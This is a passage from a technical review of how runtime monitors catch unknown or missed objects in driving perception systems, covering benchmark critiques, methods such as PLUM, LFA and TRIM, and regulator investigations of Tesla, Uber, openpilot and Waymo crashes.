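In the worst case, more than 1,000 of the 1,761 photos had no influence on the published scores. This can make a worse system look better. Suppose a test contains 100 unknown objects. One detector puts boxes on 80 of them, and its monitor flags 60. Another detector puts boxes on only 10, and its monitor flags 9. The first system wrongly accepts 25% of its unknown boxes and the second 10%, so the second has the better FPR95, even though it flagged only 9 unknown objects and the first flagged 60.

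Montoya and colleagues therefore also report the share of labelled unknown objects that a system finds and flags, and the share that it mistakes for a known class. But nobody has labelled every unknown object in the photos, so correctly flagging an unlabelled camel counts as a false alarm. For this reason they recommend reporting the old scores as well.

### How the benchmark's users have responded

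Du and colleagues had already discussed objects that the detector misses in an appendix to the VOS paper. They say that any object the detector puts a box on should belong to a known class, which is a narrower aim than finding every unknown object. They also report that on BDD100K, VOS puts boxes on 25% more unknown objects than an ordinary detector and rejects 63% more.

The interpretation depends on how many boxes the ordinary system rejects. With the energy score and no retraining, it rejected about 40% of the boxes on COCO photos, so out of 100 boxes, 60 unknown objects would be accepted as known. VOS would output 125 boxes and reject about 65, which also leaves 60. If these figures apply together, VOS lets through the same number of false labels but finds and flags 25 objects that the ordinary detector ignored. Those extra detections are a benefit, but they would lower FPR95 from about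 60% to 48% even though the number of false labels stayed the same.

Lee, Park and Kang cite both audits and still use the original benchmark, but they add a check. For each detection, they also score a box of the same size on an empty part of the same image. A monitor that responds only to objects should not be able to separate empty patches of road scenes from empty patches of everyday photos, so its AUROC on these boxes should be 0.50. The AUROC of their monitor, PLUM, stayed within 0.06 of this on BDD100K. It reached 0.74 on PASCAL VOC with OpenImages, so PLUM's scores there depend partly on which photo collection an image comes from.

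This is some of the best evidence that a monitor can do well on the BDD100K test without simply detecting that a photo isn't a road scene, but the check covers only empty patches. A more demanding check would test whether PLUM accepts known objects in everyday photos, such as a car in a driveway.

### The distance again, from a better layer

PLUM is itself a Mahalanobis monitor. It takes the features inside each box from the last stage of the backbone, divides the feature vector by its length as Mahalanobis++ does, and measures the distance to the nearest class mean with a shared covariance. It mixes the covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction, which keeps tiny variances from dominating the distance. PLUM is a rare case of a repaired distance being tested on object detectors, although the published comparisons don't isolate the effect of the normalisation.

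The new step is to compare each box only with known objects of similar size. Small boxes tend to have different distances from large ones, and boxes cut off by the edge of the image differ from complete ones. PLUM sorts boxes into groups by size and contact with the edge. Its output is

u = (1 + m) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of reference boxes in the group and m is the number whose scores are at least as unusual as the new box's. If 4 of 999 reference boxes are at least as unusual, u is 0.005, and a monitor with a 5% limit raises an alarm.

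Lee, Park and Kang ran PLUM and several other monitors on the same Faster R-CNN, except for VOS, which used its own retrained version. The table shows the results for BDD100K. The nearest-neighbour monitor measures the distance to stored training vectors instead of to a class mean.

| Monitor | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.77 | 0.79 | 60% | 56% |
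| Ordinary Mahalanobis distance | 0.88 | 0.87 | 57% | 59% |
| VOS | 0.87 | 0.89 | 46% | 37% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.91 | 43% | 39% |
| SAFE | 0.92 | 0.95 | 24% | 14% |
| PLUM | 0.95 | 0.98 | 24% | 14% |

The ordinary distance performs badly mainly because of which layer its features come from and how its threshold is set. PLUM's distance had an average FPR95 of 60% across both photo collections when computed from the layer just before the class scores. Computing it from the last backbone stage instead reduced this to 39%, and also comparing boxes within groups reduced it to 19%. Lee, Park and Kang argue that the detector's final layers exist only to separate known classes, so they may discard whatever makes an unknown object different.

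Grouping also spreads false alarms more evenly. With one threshold for all boxes, the share of known objects rejected ranged from 0% to 37% across groups. It was highest for small boxes and boxes at the edge of the image, such as those around a distant pedestrian or a cyclist just entering the camera's view. PLUM kept the rate between about 3% and 6% in every group.

Even so, with about 21 boxes per BDD100K image, rejecting 5% of known objects means roughly one false alarm per image.

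### Near and distant unknown objects

The comparison between monitors changes when the unknown objects resemble the known classes. Montoya and colleagues divided their PASCAL VOC photos into "near" unknowns, such as zebras, foxes and laptops, and "far" unknowns. They call the BDD100K photos "farther" because these scored even lower for similarity to the training data in an image-comparison model.

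Monitors that use features, including the Mahalanobis distance, beat those that use class scores only on the farther objects, where they identified about 9% of the objects compared with about 3%. Monitors that combine features with class scores also identified about 3%. Their AUROC fell as the objects became less familiar, whereas the feature-based monitors had their highest AUROC on these photos.

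No group had a similarly clear lead on near objects, where the average was about 14%. The usual scores, AUROC and FPR95, barely showed the difference between the near and far tests.

Lee, Park and Kang's results for PASCAL VOC confirm that the ordinary distance is weak when the unfamiliar photos resemble the training data. Its AUROC was 0.58 with unfamiliar photos from COCO, compared with 0.79 for SAFE, 0.90 for VOS and 0.91 for PLUM. VOS therefore outperformed SAFE in this test, the reverse of their order in the BDD100K test. Lee, Park and Kang cite an analysis in which VOS's advantage also largely disappears when the known and unknown objects both come from COCO. PLUM correctly flagged a giraffe that the detector had labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96, but accepted a zebra that looked more like a horse.

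Montoya and colleagues' published list of monitors includes VOS, nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance, but not SAFE, BAM or PLUM. The BDD100K benchmark also lacks near unknowns photographed on real roads, such as a mobility scooter that resembles a motorcycle. The closest test is Kösel and colleagues' LiDAR benchmark, but its published results don't include the Mahalanobis distance.

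## Can a monitor notice an object the detector missed?

SAFE, BAM and PLUM score only the boxes a detector outputs, so they can't flag a pedestrian who has no box. To catch a missed object, a monitor has to assess the whole frame, search the feature map outside the boxes, or compare the detector's output with another source.

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold makes it output more boxes and can recover missed objects, but the threshold may have to be very low. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, tried this with a traffic-sign detector. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed about 25% of the signs in a Belgian dataset, 50% when they added simulated rain and 60% with simulated fog. To reduce the miss rate to 25% in rain or fog, they would have had to accept every box the detector proposed, however low its score.

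### Unfamiliar frames or failed frames?

Researchers disagree about how a monitor that evaluates whole frames should define a bad frame. Some flag unfamiliar frames, which requires only normal data. Because detectors often fail on familiar scenes and succeed on unfamiliar ones, others prefer introspection, which requires examples of past failures.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should be judged by how well they catch a model's errors. They tested image classifiers, not object detectors. Using the known labels, they simulated a perfect unfamiliarity monitor, which rejects every out-of-distribution (OOD) image and accepts every in-distribution (ID) one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. When the OOD images showed new classes, the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in over half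 of the 18 tests. It did worse when the OOD images were familiar images with altered brightness, blur or adversarial changes.

The perfect monitor also rejected many correct answers. One of the classifiers was still right on 55% of CIFAR-10 photos brightened by a factor of three, so more than half of the monitor's rejections of those photos would be needless.

The 7% figure depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 94% of familiar images right but must get every image of a new class wrong. With 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 600 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on new ones. A monitor that perfectly identifies unfamiliar images then catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 100 of the images show new classes, the same monitor catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. Ordinary driving is closer to the 14% case, since unusual objects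 are rare.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance, and found that they ranked differently at spotting OOD images than at spotting errors. They stress that the same monitor can be scored either way. One simple way to improve a monitor meant to catch errors is to fit its model of normal data only to the training images that the network gets right. For a monitor that encloses normal features in boxes, as BAM does, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with a very small loss of precision.

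In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind CODA) raise a different objection, that the features may not contain the necessary information. They trained a classifier on planes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to pick out photos of dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the training didn't require the network to learn the difference between cats and dogs. Training a monitor on failures wouldn't necessarily help, since it would use the same features.

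The best defence of measuring unfamiliarity is that a monitor trained on failures is limited to the same object classes as the detector. Its training labels mark a frame as bad when the detector missed an annotated object, such as a pedestrian, so a frame in which it missed an unlabelled mattress counts as good. Such a monitor may also learn the circumstances of failure in one dataset, such as a particular city or camera, and be of little use elsewhere.

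Those who expect the monitor to fail can answer that detectors often miss children, distant pedestrians and half-hidden cyclists in ordinary scenes, and that a measure of unfamiliarity is unlikely to flag them. Both replies can be right, because they concern different missed objects.

### From missed signs to bad stretches of road

The traffic-sign study is an early example of predicting failure. It relies on the observation that a missed sign often still causes a strong response somewhere inside the detector. The monitor works as follows:

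1. It takes one of the detector's feature maps, finds the strongest response at each position, and marks the areas above a cutoff.
2. It ignores areas where the detector has already output a box.
3. For each remaining area, it collects the highest value of every feature from 33 feature maps, 4,640 numbers in all.
4. A small classifier, trained on missed signs and on areas that merely looked promising, decides whether the area contains a missed sign.

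When the monitor was set to catch 80% of the misses, 90% of its alarms on the Belgian images were correct. On German images, which neither the detector nor the monitor had been trained on, 91% were correct. Simulated fog lowered the Belgian figure to 77%. For a separate classifier that examined the boxes the detector had rejected, only 49% of alarms were correct in normal conditions.

These results are strong, and the alarm also gives a location. However, the 80% includes only missed signs that left a marked area in roughly the right place. It excludes signs that caused no strong response, so the monitor still has a blind spot for objects that an earlier stage of the network misses. Traffic signs are also designed to stand out, unlike pedestrians in dark coats.

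The same three researchers, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, later predicted detection quality for whole frames in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*. They calculated Faster R-CNN's mAP for each frame and labelled the lowest-scoring frames as failures. Their monitor is a small classifier that predicts these failures from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature in the last backbone layer.

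When the detector and monitor were trained and tested on the same dataset, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. When they were trained on KITTI and tested on BDD100K, it was 0.86 with a small backbone and 0.83 with a larger one. When they were trained on BDD100K and tested on KITTI, it fell to 0.70 with the small backbone and 0.59 with the larger one. This drop is some of the best evidence that lessons from past failures may not carry over to new places.

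Rahman and colleagues also tested a much simpler warning sign, the number of confident boxes, because they expected crowded frames to be harder. On KITTI with the larger backbone, this had an AUROC of 0.11, which means the bad frames were mostly those with few boxes. Warning when there were few boxes instead would have given an AUROC of 0.89, slightly better than the trained monitor's 0.85. On BDD100K, the reversed signal would have reached only about 0.64, compared with 0.80 for the trained monitor.

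A detector's accuracy can also jump between two almost identical frames, so a monitor that judges single frames raises needless alarms. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) therefore predicted the mAP over ten consecutive frames and raised an alarm when it fell below 0.4. They used features from every stage of the backbone and tested Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

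The detector was trained on one driving dataset and the monitor on a second, and both were tested on a third. The monitor's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93 in all eight tests, compared with 0.56 to 0.75 for a similar monitor that used only the last layer. The exact values are doubtful because some are inconsistent with the false-alarm rates reported alongside them. In one test, the monitor caught 95% of the bad windows while flagging 6.4% of the good ones, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.89, but the paper gives 0.87.

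Even so, the monitor transferred to a new dataset much better than the earlier one. Training the monitor on roads the detector had never seen may have helped, since the detector's mistakes there are more like those it will make after deployment. The researchers also added artificial fog, rain and snow to the training images, so it's hard to say which change mattered most.

A ten-frame mAP is still a poor way to detect one missed pedestrian. If there are four pedestrians and the detector finds the same three in all ten frames, the average precision for pedestrians can be as high as 0.75, well above the limit.

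### LFA: which camera frames contain a miss?

Keser and Knoll's June 2026 monitor, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), predicts whether a camera detector has missed at least one vehicle or person in a frame. They trained each detector on one part of a dataset, ran it on a second part to find which frames contained a miss, trained the monitor on those results, and tested it on a third part. The separation matters because a detector makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images.

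The monitor receives four vectors of averaged features, one from each stage of the backbone, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. LFA converts the vectors to a common length and passes them to a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each stage. A final classifier outputs the probability of a miss.

The table gives the AUROC for LFA and for two simpler monitors trained on the same labels, one using only the detector's confidence scores and the other only the last backbone stage. The last column gives the share of bad frames that LFA failed to flag at its chosen threshold.

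| Dataset | Detector | Confidence scores | Last stage | LFA | Bad frames LFA missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 | 20% |
| KITTI | DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 | 21% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 3% |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 13% |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, but on the larger and more varied BDD100K it beats plain confidence scores by at most 0.015. Confidence scores do surprisingly well, given that a missed object has no score of its own. Presumably the scores of the other boxes reflect how difficult the scene is.

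On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, averaging the four stages gave an AUROC of 0.820. A little over half of LFA's improvement over the last stage alone therefore came from using more stages, and the rest from learning the weights. LFA gave half of the weight to the second stage on KITTI and two-thirds to the third stage on BDD100K, with almost none to the first stage on either dataset.

The monitor that missed only 3% of the bad frames in the table has an AUROC of 0.72, so it must also have flagged at least a quarter of the good frames, and probably more. For DETR on KITTI, the last-stage monitor had a lower AUROC than LFA but missed only 6% of the bad frames at its threshold, compared with 21% for LFA.

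Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR making so few errors that bad frames were rare, but their other figures suggest otherwise. The last-stage monitor has an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.95. If that score refers to bad frames, as is usual, it and the monitor's AUROC can both be correct only if at least about 60% of the test frames contained a miss. All four tests use the same dataset for training and testing, so they don't show whether LFA would work in another city. The comparison also leaves out distance-based monitors.

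### TRIM: does it help to watch several LiDAR frames?

A pedestrian walking behind a parked car disappears from view gradually, so a series of frames might contain a warning that a single frame lacks. Yatbaz and colleagues test this idea with their October 2026 monitor, TRIM, which they run on CenterPoint using LiDAR scans from nuScenes.

TRIM summarises each feature over the top-down grid with five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version does this for an early and a middle layer of the backbone, giving 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network then processes the current frame and the three before it. The labelled frames are half a second apart, so the four span 1.5 seconds.

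The training data contained 22,507 frames, and in about 14% of them the detector missed a road user in the zone ahead of the car. The test data contained 6,019 frames from other scenes, including 918 with such a miss.

| Monitor | AUROC | Good frames flagged when catching 95% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint's highest confidence score | 0.436 | 96% |
| Distance to familiar good frames | 0.617 | 87% |
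| TRIM with one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| TRIM with four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The second row is a direct test of unfamiliarity on driving data. It measures how far a frame's summary is from those of the 50 most similar training frames in which CenterPoint missed nothing. This distance contains some information about misses. A network trained on failures reached 0.679 using the same single-frame summary, so training on failures helped, but not dramatically. The test didn't include the Mahalanobis distance, which could do better or worse.

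Going from one frame to four raised the AUROC by 0.018. The result varied by only about 0.003 when the researchers retrained the monitor, but they acknowledge that this doesn't account for which 150 scenes happened to be in the test. Using two frames gave almost as high an AUROC as using eight. The practical gain is also modest. To catch 80% of the bad frames, TRIM has to flag 50% of the good ones when it uses four frames and 54% when it uses one.

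Confidence does worse than guessing here. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because bad frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one is more likely to have a very high score. In the earlier KITTI experiment, however, bad frames had few boxes. The difference may come from how frames were labeled. If a detector misses one car out of ten, the frame is bad under TRIM's rule but still has a high mAP. If it misses the only car in the frame, the frame is bad under both rules. These monitors may therefore be learning, in part, how crowded a scene is.

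A test of advance warning suggests the same thing. A version of TRIM that also used a later layer had an AUROC of 0.692 for misses in the current frame and 0.687 for misses 1.5 seconds later. If the monitor were responding to traces of a particular hidden pedestrian, its AUROC would probably fall more quickly. It may instead be recognising difficult stretches of road, though a miss that lasts for several frames would produce a similar result.

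The later layer made TRIM slightly worse, while LFA hardly used the earliest one. Early layers have finer grids, which may suit LiDAR because a distant pedestrian appears as only a few points. TRIM's final network takes less than 0.2 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, so speed is no obstacle. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM only as one source of evidence among several, given the number of false alarms.

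### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

LFA and TRIM take only the detector's own features as input, so they can't use information that the detector has discarded. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann et al., March 2026) adds a second network, DINO, which learned general visual features from unlabelled photos. Despite its name, DINO is unrelated to the DINO-DETR detector.

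The monitor condenses YOLOv8's features and DINO's features into two vectors of 64 numbers each. Training pushes the vectors to point in similar directions when YOLOv8 has found everyone in the image and in different directions when it has missed someone. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b are the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random vectors with 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so an image that confuses either network should raise an alarm by default.

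The researchers tested the monitor on 2,693 everyday COCO photos containing people. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the photos and 84.5% of those in the photos the monitor accepted. The monitor's AUROC for recognising photos with a missed person was 0.93.

Three monitors based on unfamiliarity, including a nearest-neighbour distance, scored between 0.52 and 0.54 on the same task. They used YOLOv8's features and were trained only on photos in which it found everyone. On ordinary photos, unfamiliarity was almost no help in telling whether YOLOv8 had missed someone. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since only the new monitor was trained on examples of failure. However, a classifier trained on the same labels using DINO's features alone raised the share of people found only to 69.1%, so most of the gain seems to require both networks.

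The improvement from 64.3% to 84.5% also depends on how many photos the monitor rejects. Its threshold is set to reject 5% of the safe photos, but the paper doesn't give the total for safe and unsafe photos combined. The published figures can still be used to calculate the minimum share of people who were in rejected photos. The photos show 10,777 people, and YOLOv8 found about 6,930 of them. Even if all of those were in accepted photos, they would be 84.5% of only about 8,200 people. At least 24% of the people were therefore in rejected photos, and probably many more, since YOLOv8 must have found some of the people in those photos too.

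Zimmermann and colleagues then applied the same threshold to images in six other styles. The table shows the percentage of people found in accepted images.

| Style | No monitor | Nearest neighbours | YOLOv8 compared with DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 13.2 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| Sketch | 24.9 | 32.7 | 29.5 |
| Painting | 29.7 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| Tattoo | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
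| Bad weather | 66.1 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Average | 29.1 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

The new monitor loses most of its advantage on images in new styles. The nearest-neighbour distance comes within 1.4 points of it on average and does better on sketches and handmade objects. This is the study's best result for unfamiliarity, and it makes sense because the detector is more often wrong on unfamiliar images when the style changes. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% on new styles as well, but its results give 34.2%.

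None of these are driving images, and a car is unlikely to encounter pencil drawings. The weather row is the most relevant to driving, and there the monitor adds about five points. Running DINO alongside the detector takes considerable extra computation, which the researchers haven't yet measured.

### Body parts, second cameras and earlier frames

Other checks look for contradictions instead of predicting failure from features. In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to find heads, hands, legs and other body parts. If it finds a part that isn't inside any person box, the monitor reports a missed person. This can help when a pedestrian is half hidden, because a visible arm is still recognizable even though the pedestrian may not look much like a whole person.

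In tests of three person detectors on COCO photos, the body-part check flagged 40% to 44% of the photos in which the detector had missed someone, and 77% to 85% of its alarms were correct. A second person detector, used as the check instead, flagged only 3% to 20% of those photos. The two person detectors had learned the same task from the same images, so they probably missed many of the same people. Adding a similar detector is therefore a weak safeguard.

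This test leaves out people who appear small in the image, because the minimum box area was 2,247 pixels. With the 1,000-pixel camera from the earlier example, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers only about 2,125 pixels at 20 metres. A car needs to detect people much farther away, where hands and feet are a few pixels across.

The checks by Ramanagopal and colleagues rely on the detector finding the object at another moment or from another angle. The checks use a tracker and a stereo pair of cameras to predict where boxes should appear. A missing box may mean the detector missed a car, but the tracker may also have drifted or the original box may have been wrong. A classifier therefore examines the position, size, confidence and overlap of the boxes before raising an alarm.

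They trained this system entirely on images from a video game and tested it on KITTI. Its average precision at identifying missed cars was 0.87 to 0.94 with tracking, depending on the detector, and 0.77 to 0.88 with stereo. With the best detector, tracking produced 1,335 alarms and stereo 1,509, but only 493 were common to both, so using both methods finds more misses than using either alone. Calculating the classifier's inputs and running it takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, excluding tracking and stereo matching.

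As with the traffic signs, the high scores cover only the candidates that the system generates. Ramanagopal and colleagues say that their system can't flag an object the detector never finds. If the network treats a traffic cone as background, there is no contradiction to find. Looking for body parts doesn't help with a cone either, and the labels used to train LFA and TRIM don't count it as a miss. For such objects, a check that doesn't need a class list is more promising, like the LiDAR search used to build CODA, which found far more of the large hazards than Faster R-CNN did.

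## Have monitors in cars on public roads warned in time?

Researchers tested the monitors described so far on recorded data. Carmakers also run monitors on public roads, but they publish little about how well these work, so most of the evidence comes from crash investigations. The best-documented case is a Tesla system that is meant to detect when the car's cameras can't see well and alert the driver. In the crashes that US investigators have reviewed, it either didn't alert the driver or did so too late.

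### Tesla's degradation detection system

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Tesla driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and needs a driver to supervise it. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. As part of that change, it developed the degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) identifies her as Johna Story, 71, who had left her car on an Arizona highway in November 2023 to help direct traffic after an earlier crash in the glare.

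On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a mandatory recall. NHTSA's notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. Investigators are also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

The alleged defect has changed too. In 2024 the question was whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility, but in 2026 the investigation is about whether the monitor, FSD's degradation detection system, fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

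NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers to its questions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

In those further crashes, FSD missed an object and gave a late alert or none, which a monitor should prevent. A monitor that compares each frame with earlier ones could flag a vehicle that FSD had tracked and then lost, but not one it never detected. The agency hasn't published how many crashes were of each kind, and it still describes its findings as concerns rather than a proven defect.

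### Where the warning time goes

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) breaks the warning into separate delays, and Tesla has to give each one for every type and severity of condition in which FSD hands control to the driver:

- the time from when the fog, dust or glare first comes into view until the system recognises it
- the time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
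- the time from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- the time from the alert until FSD disengages.

A car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) will reach a fog bank 150 metres away in five seconds. If the system takes three seconds to detect the fog and another second to issue an alert, the driver has one second left before entering it. If the system detects the fog only once the car is inside it, the car in front may already be invisible to the cameras.

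For each crash, investigators also want the number and type of visibility alerts during the drive, the time between the last alert and the impact, and the car's speed at impact. Their list of alert types includes "Non-Driver Facing". A system could therefore correctly detect poor visibility without telling the driver, which would make the detection useless as a warning.

An alert can also be too easy to overlook. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asks why Tesla made these changes, what testing it did on drivers' ability to recognise and respond to the alert, and whether drivers can swipe alerts away.

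Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks how many correct alerts, false alarms and misses two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", have produced. It also requests their thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training data. Finally, it asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses.

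Tesla hasn't made the system's method public, and one of the other questions asks for the algorithm. The questions about training data and classification thresholds suggest a trained classifier, which would make the system more like LFA than a distance-based monitor, but that is a guess. The case is evidence about recognising poor visibility and warning a driver on real roads, but it doesn't test the Mahalanobis distance. There is also little reason to assume that the plain distance would have done better, since Müller and Hein found that it often accepts images with very little contrast.

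### Tesla's position and where the case stands

Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal Arizona crash and a day after reporting it to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 the regulator still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Its concern covers the system both before and after the update.

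Tesla has also tried to improve its cameras' images. According to NHTSA, the company said during an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If that is right, the monitor would have less to detect in glare, but the claim doesn't extend to fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and for an assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each crash.

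It has also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents aren't public. Fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras, so a car that still used radar would have had an independent check on its cameras.

Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times, as Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, noted in a 2025 email to the company. A driver who does so can see the fog without an alert. But NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that FSD had reached conditions it couldn't handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency asks Tesla to account for 15 public statements and videos, including Elon Musk's reply, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions",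 to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Most of the answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the alert times for individual crashes. Answers about the general delays, the counts of hits and misses, and the algorithm were still due in August. By early December Tesla's answers were apparently still not public, and there was no sign of a recall or the investigation closing. Tesla had settled with Story's family by June on undisclosed terms.

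NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that, in a smaller case, software updates improved the detection of blocked cameras and reduced missed blockages in wet and snowy conditions. NHTSA closed the investigation because incidents were few and minor, so the closure isn't evidence of how reliably the improved monitor works.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

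On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself with an operator behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

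| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

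Each new label delayed the response because the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. Those positions could have revealed a path across the road, since a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. The software also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Even the right label might not have been enough, since the design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

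When the software predicted a collision, the car was about 23 metres away, but stopping under full braking at 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 27 metres. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The operator got an audible alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management.

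A monitor for missed objects would not have helped here, since the software had detected an object throughout. A check for consistency between frames might have helped. The object's label changed several times while the car was still more than 50 metres away, and a change from vehicle to unknown and back is suspicious whatever the object is. It is unknown whether the features computed for Herzberg were far from the training data. The alarm would also have had to slow the car automatically, because the operator was looking elsewhere.

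### openpilot and stopped vehicles

Comma.ai sells a device for about $999 that owners can add to many ordinary cars. It runs openpilot, open-source software that steers, accelerates and brakes. The regulator opened a preliminary investigation on 21 September 2026. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) says the investigation followed five crashes into stopped vehicles. Reports based on the agency's announcement say the vehicles were stopped or moving slowly in the same lane.

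In one crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a third-party modification of openpilot, and other crashes may also have involved modified software.

The evidence about perception is thin. 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026) quotes NHTSA's initial view that openpilot "may not adequately detect and respond to" stopped or slow vehicles. That could mean the software didn't detect the vehicle, or that it detected the vehicle but braked too little. The second is a real possibility, because IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that Comma.ai says it deliberately limits how hard openpilot can brake. The company also warns that its cruise control can perform worse when cars are standing in the same lane.

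If these turn out to be detection failures, a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs might miss them, because a stopped car looks much like any other car.

### Did Waymo's cars fail to see?

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so a monitor would have to make the car drive more cautiously. That helps only if the problem lies in perception. If a car detects a stop signal correctly but its planner keeps the car moving, there is no detection failure for the detector's monitor to flag.

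The first of two recent Waymo recalls concerns school buses. The investigation began with a robotaxi in Atlanta that, in NHTSA's words, "failed to remain stopped" near a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out in September 2025. In December, Waymo filed a recall for a software issue that could cause its cars to pass such buses. It had already updated every affected car by 17 November, but most of the incidents identified in the investigation happened after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

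"Failed to remain stopped" suggests that the car stopped first, so it had probably detected something. But it could have detected the bus without detecting that the stop arm was out. The detector could also have put a perfect box on the bus while another part of the system misread the lights, or read them correctly and applied the wrong rule. Only applying the wrong rule would be purely a decision error. The agency described the recall as a "software issue", which fits all of these possibilities, and its new inquiry shows that the cause of the later incidents was still unsettled.

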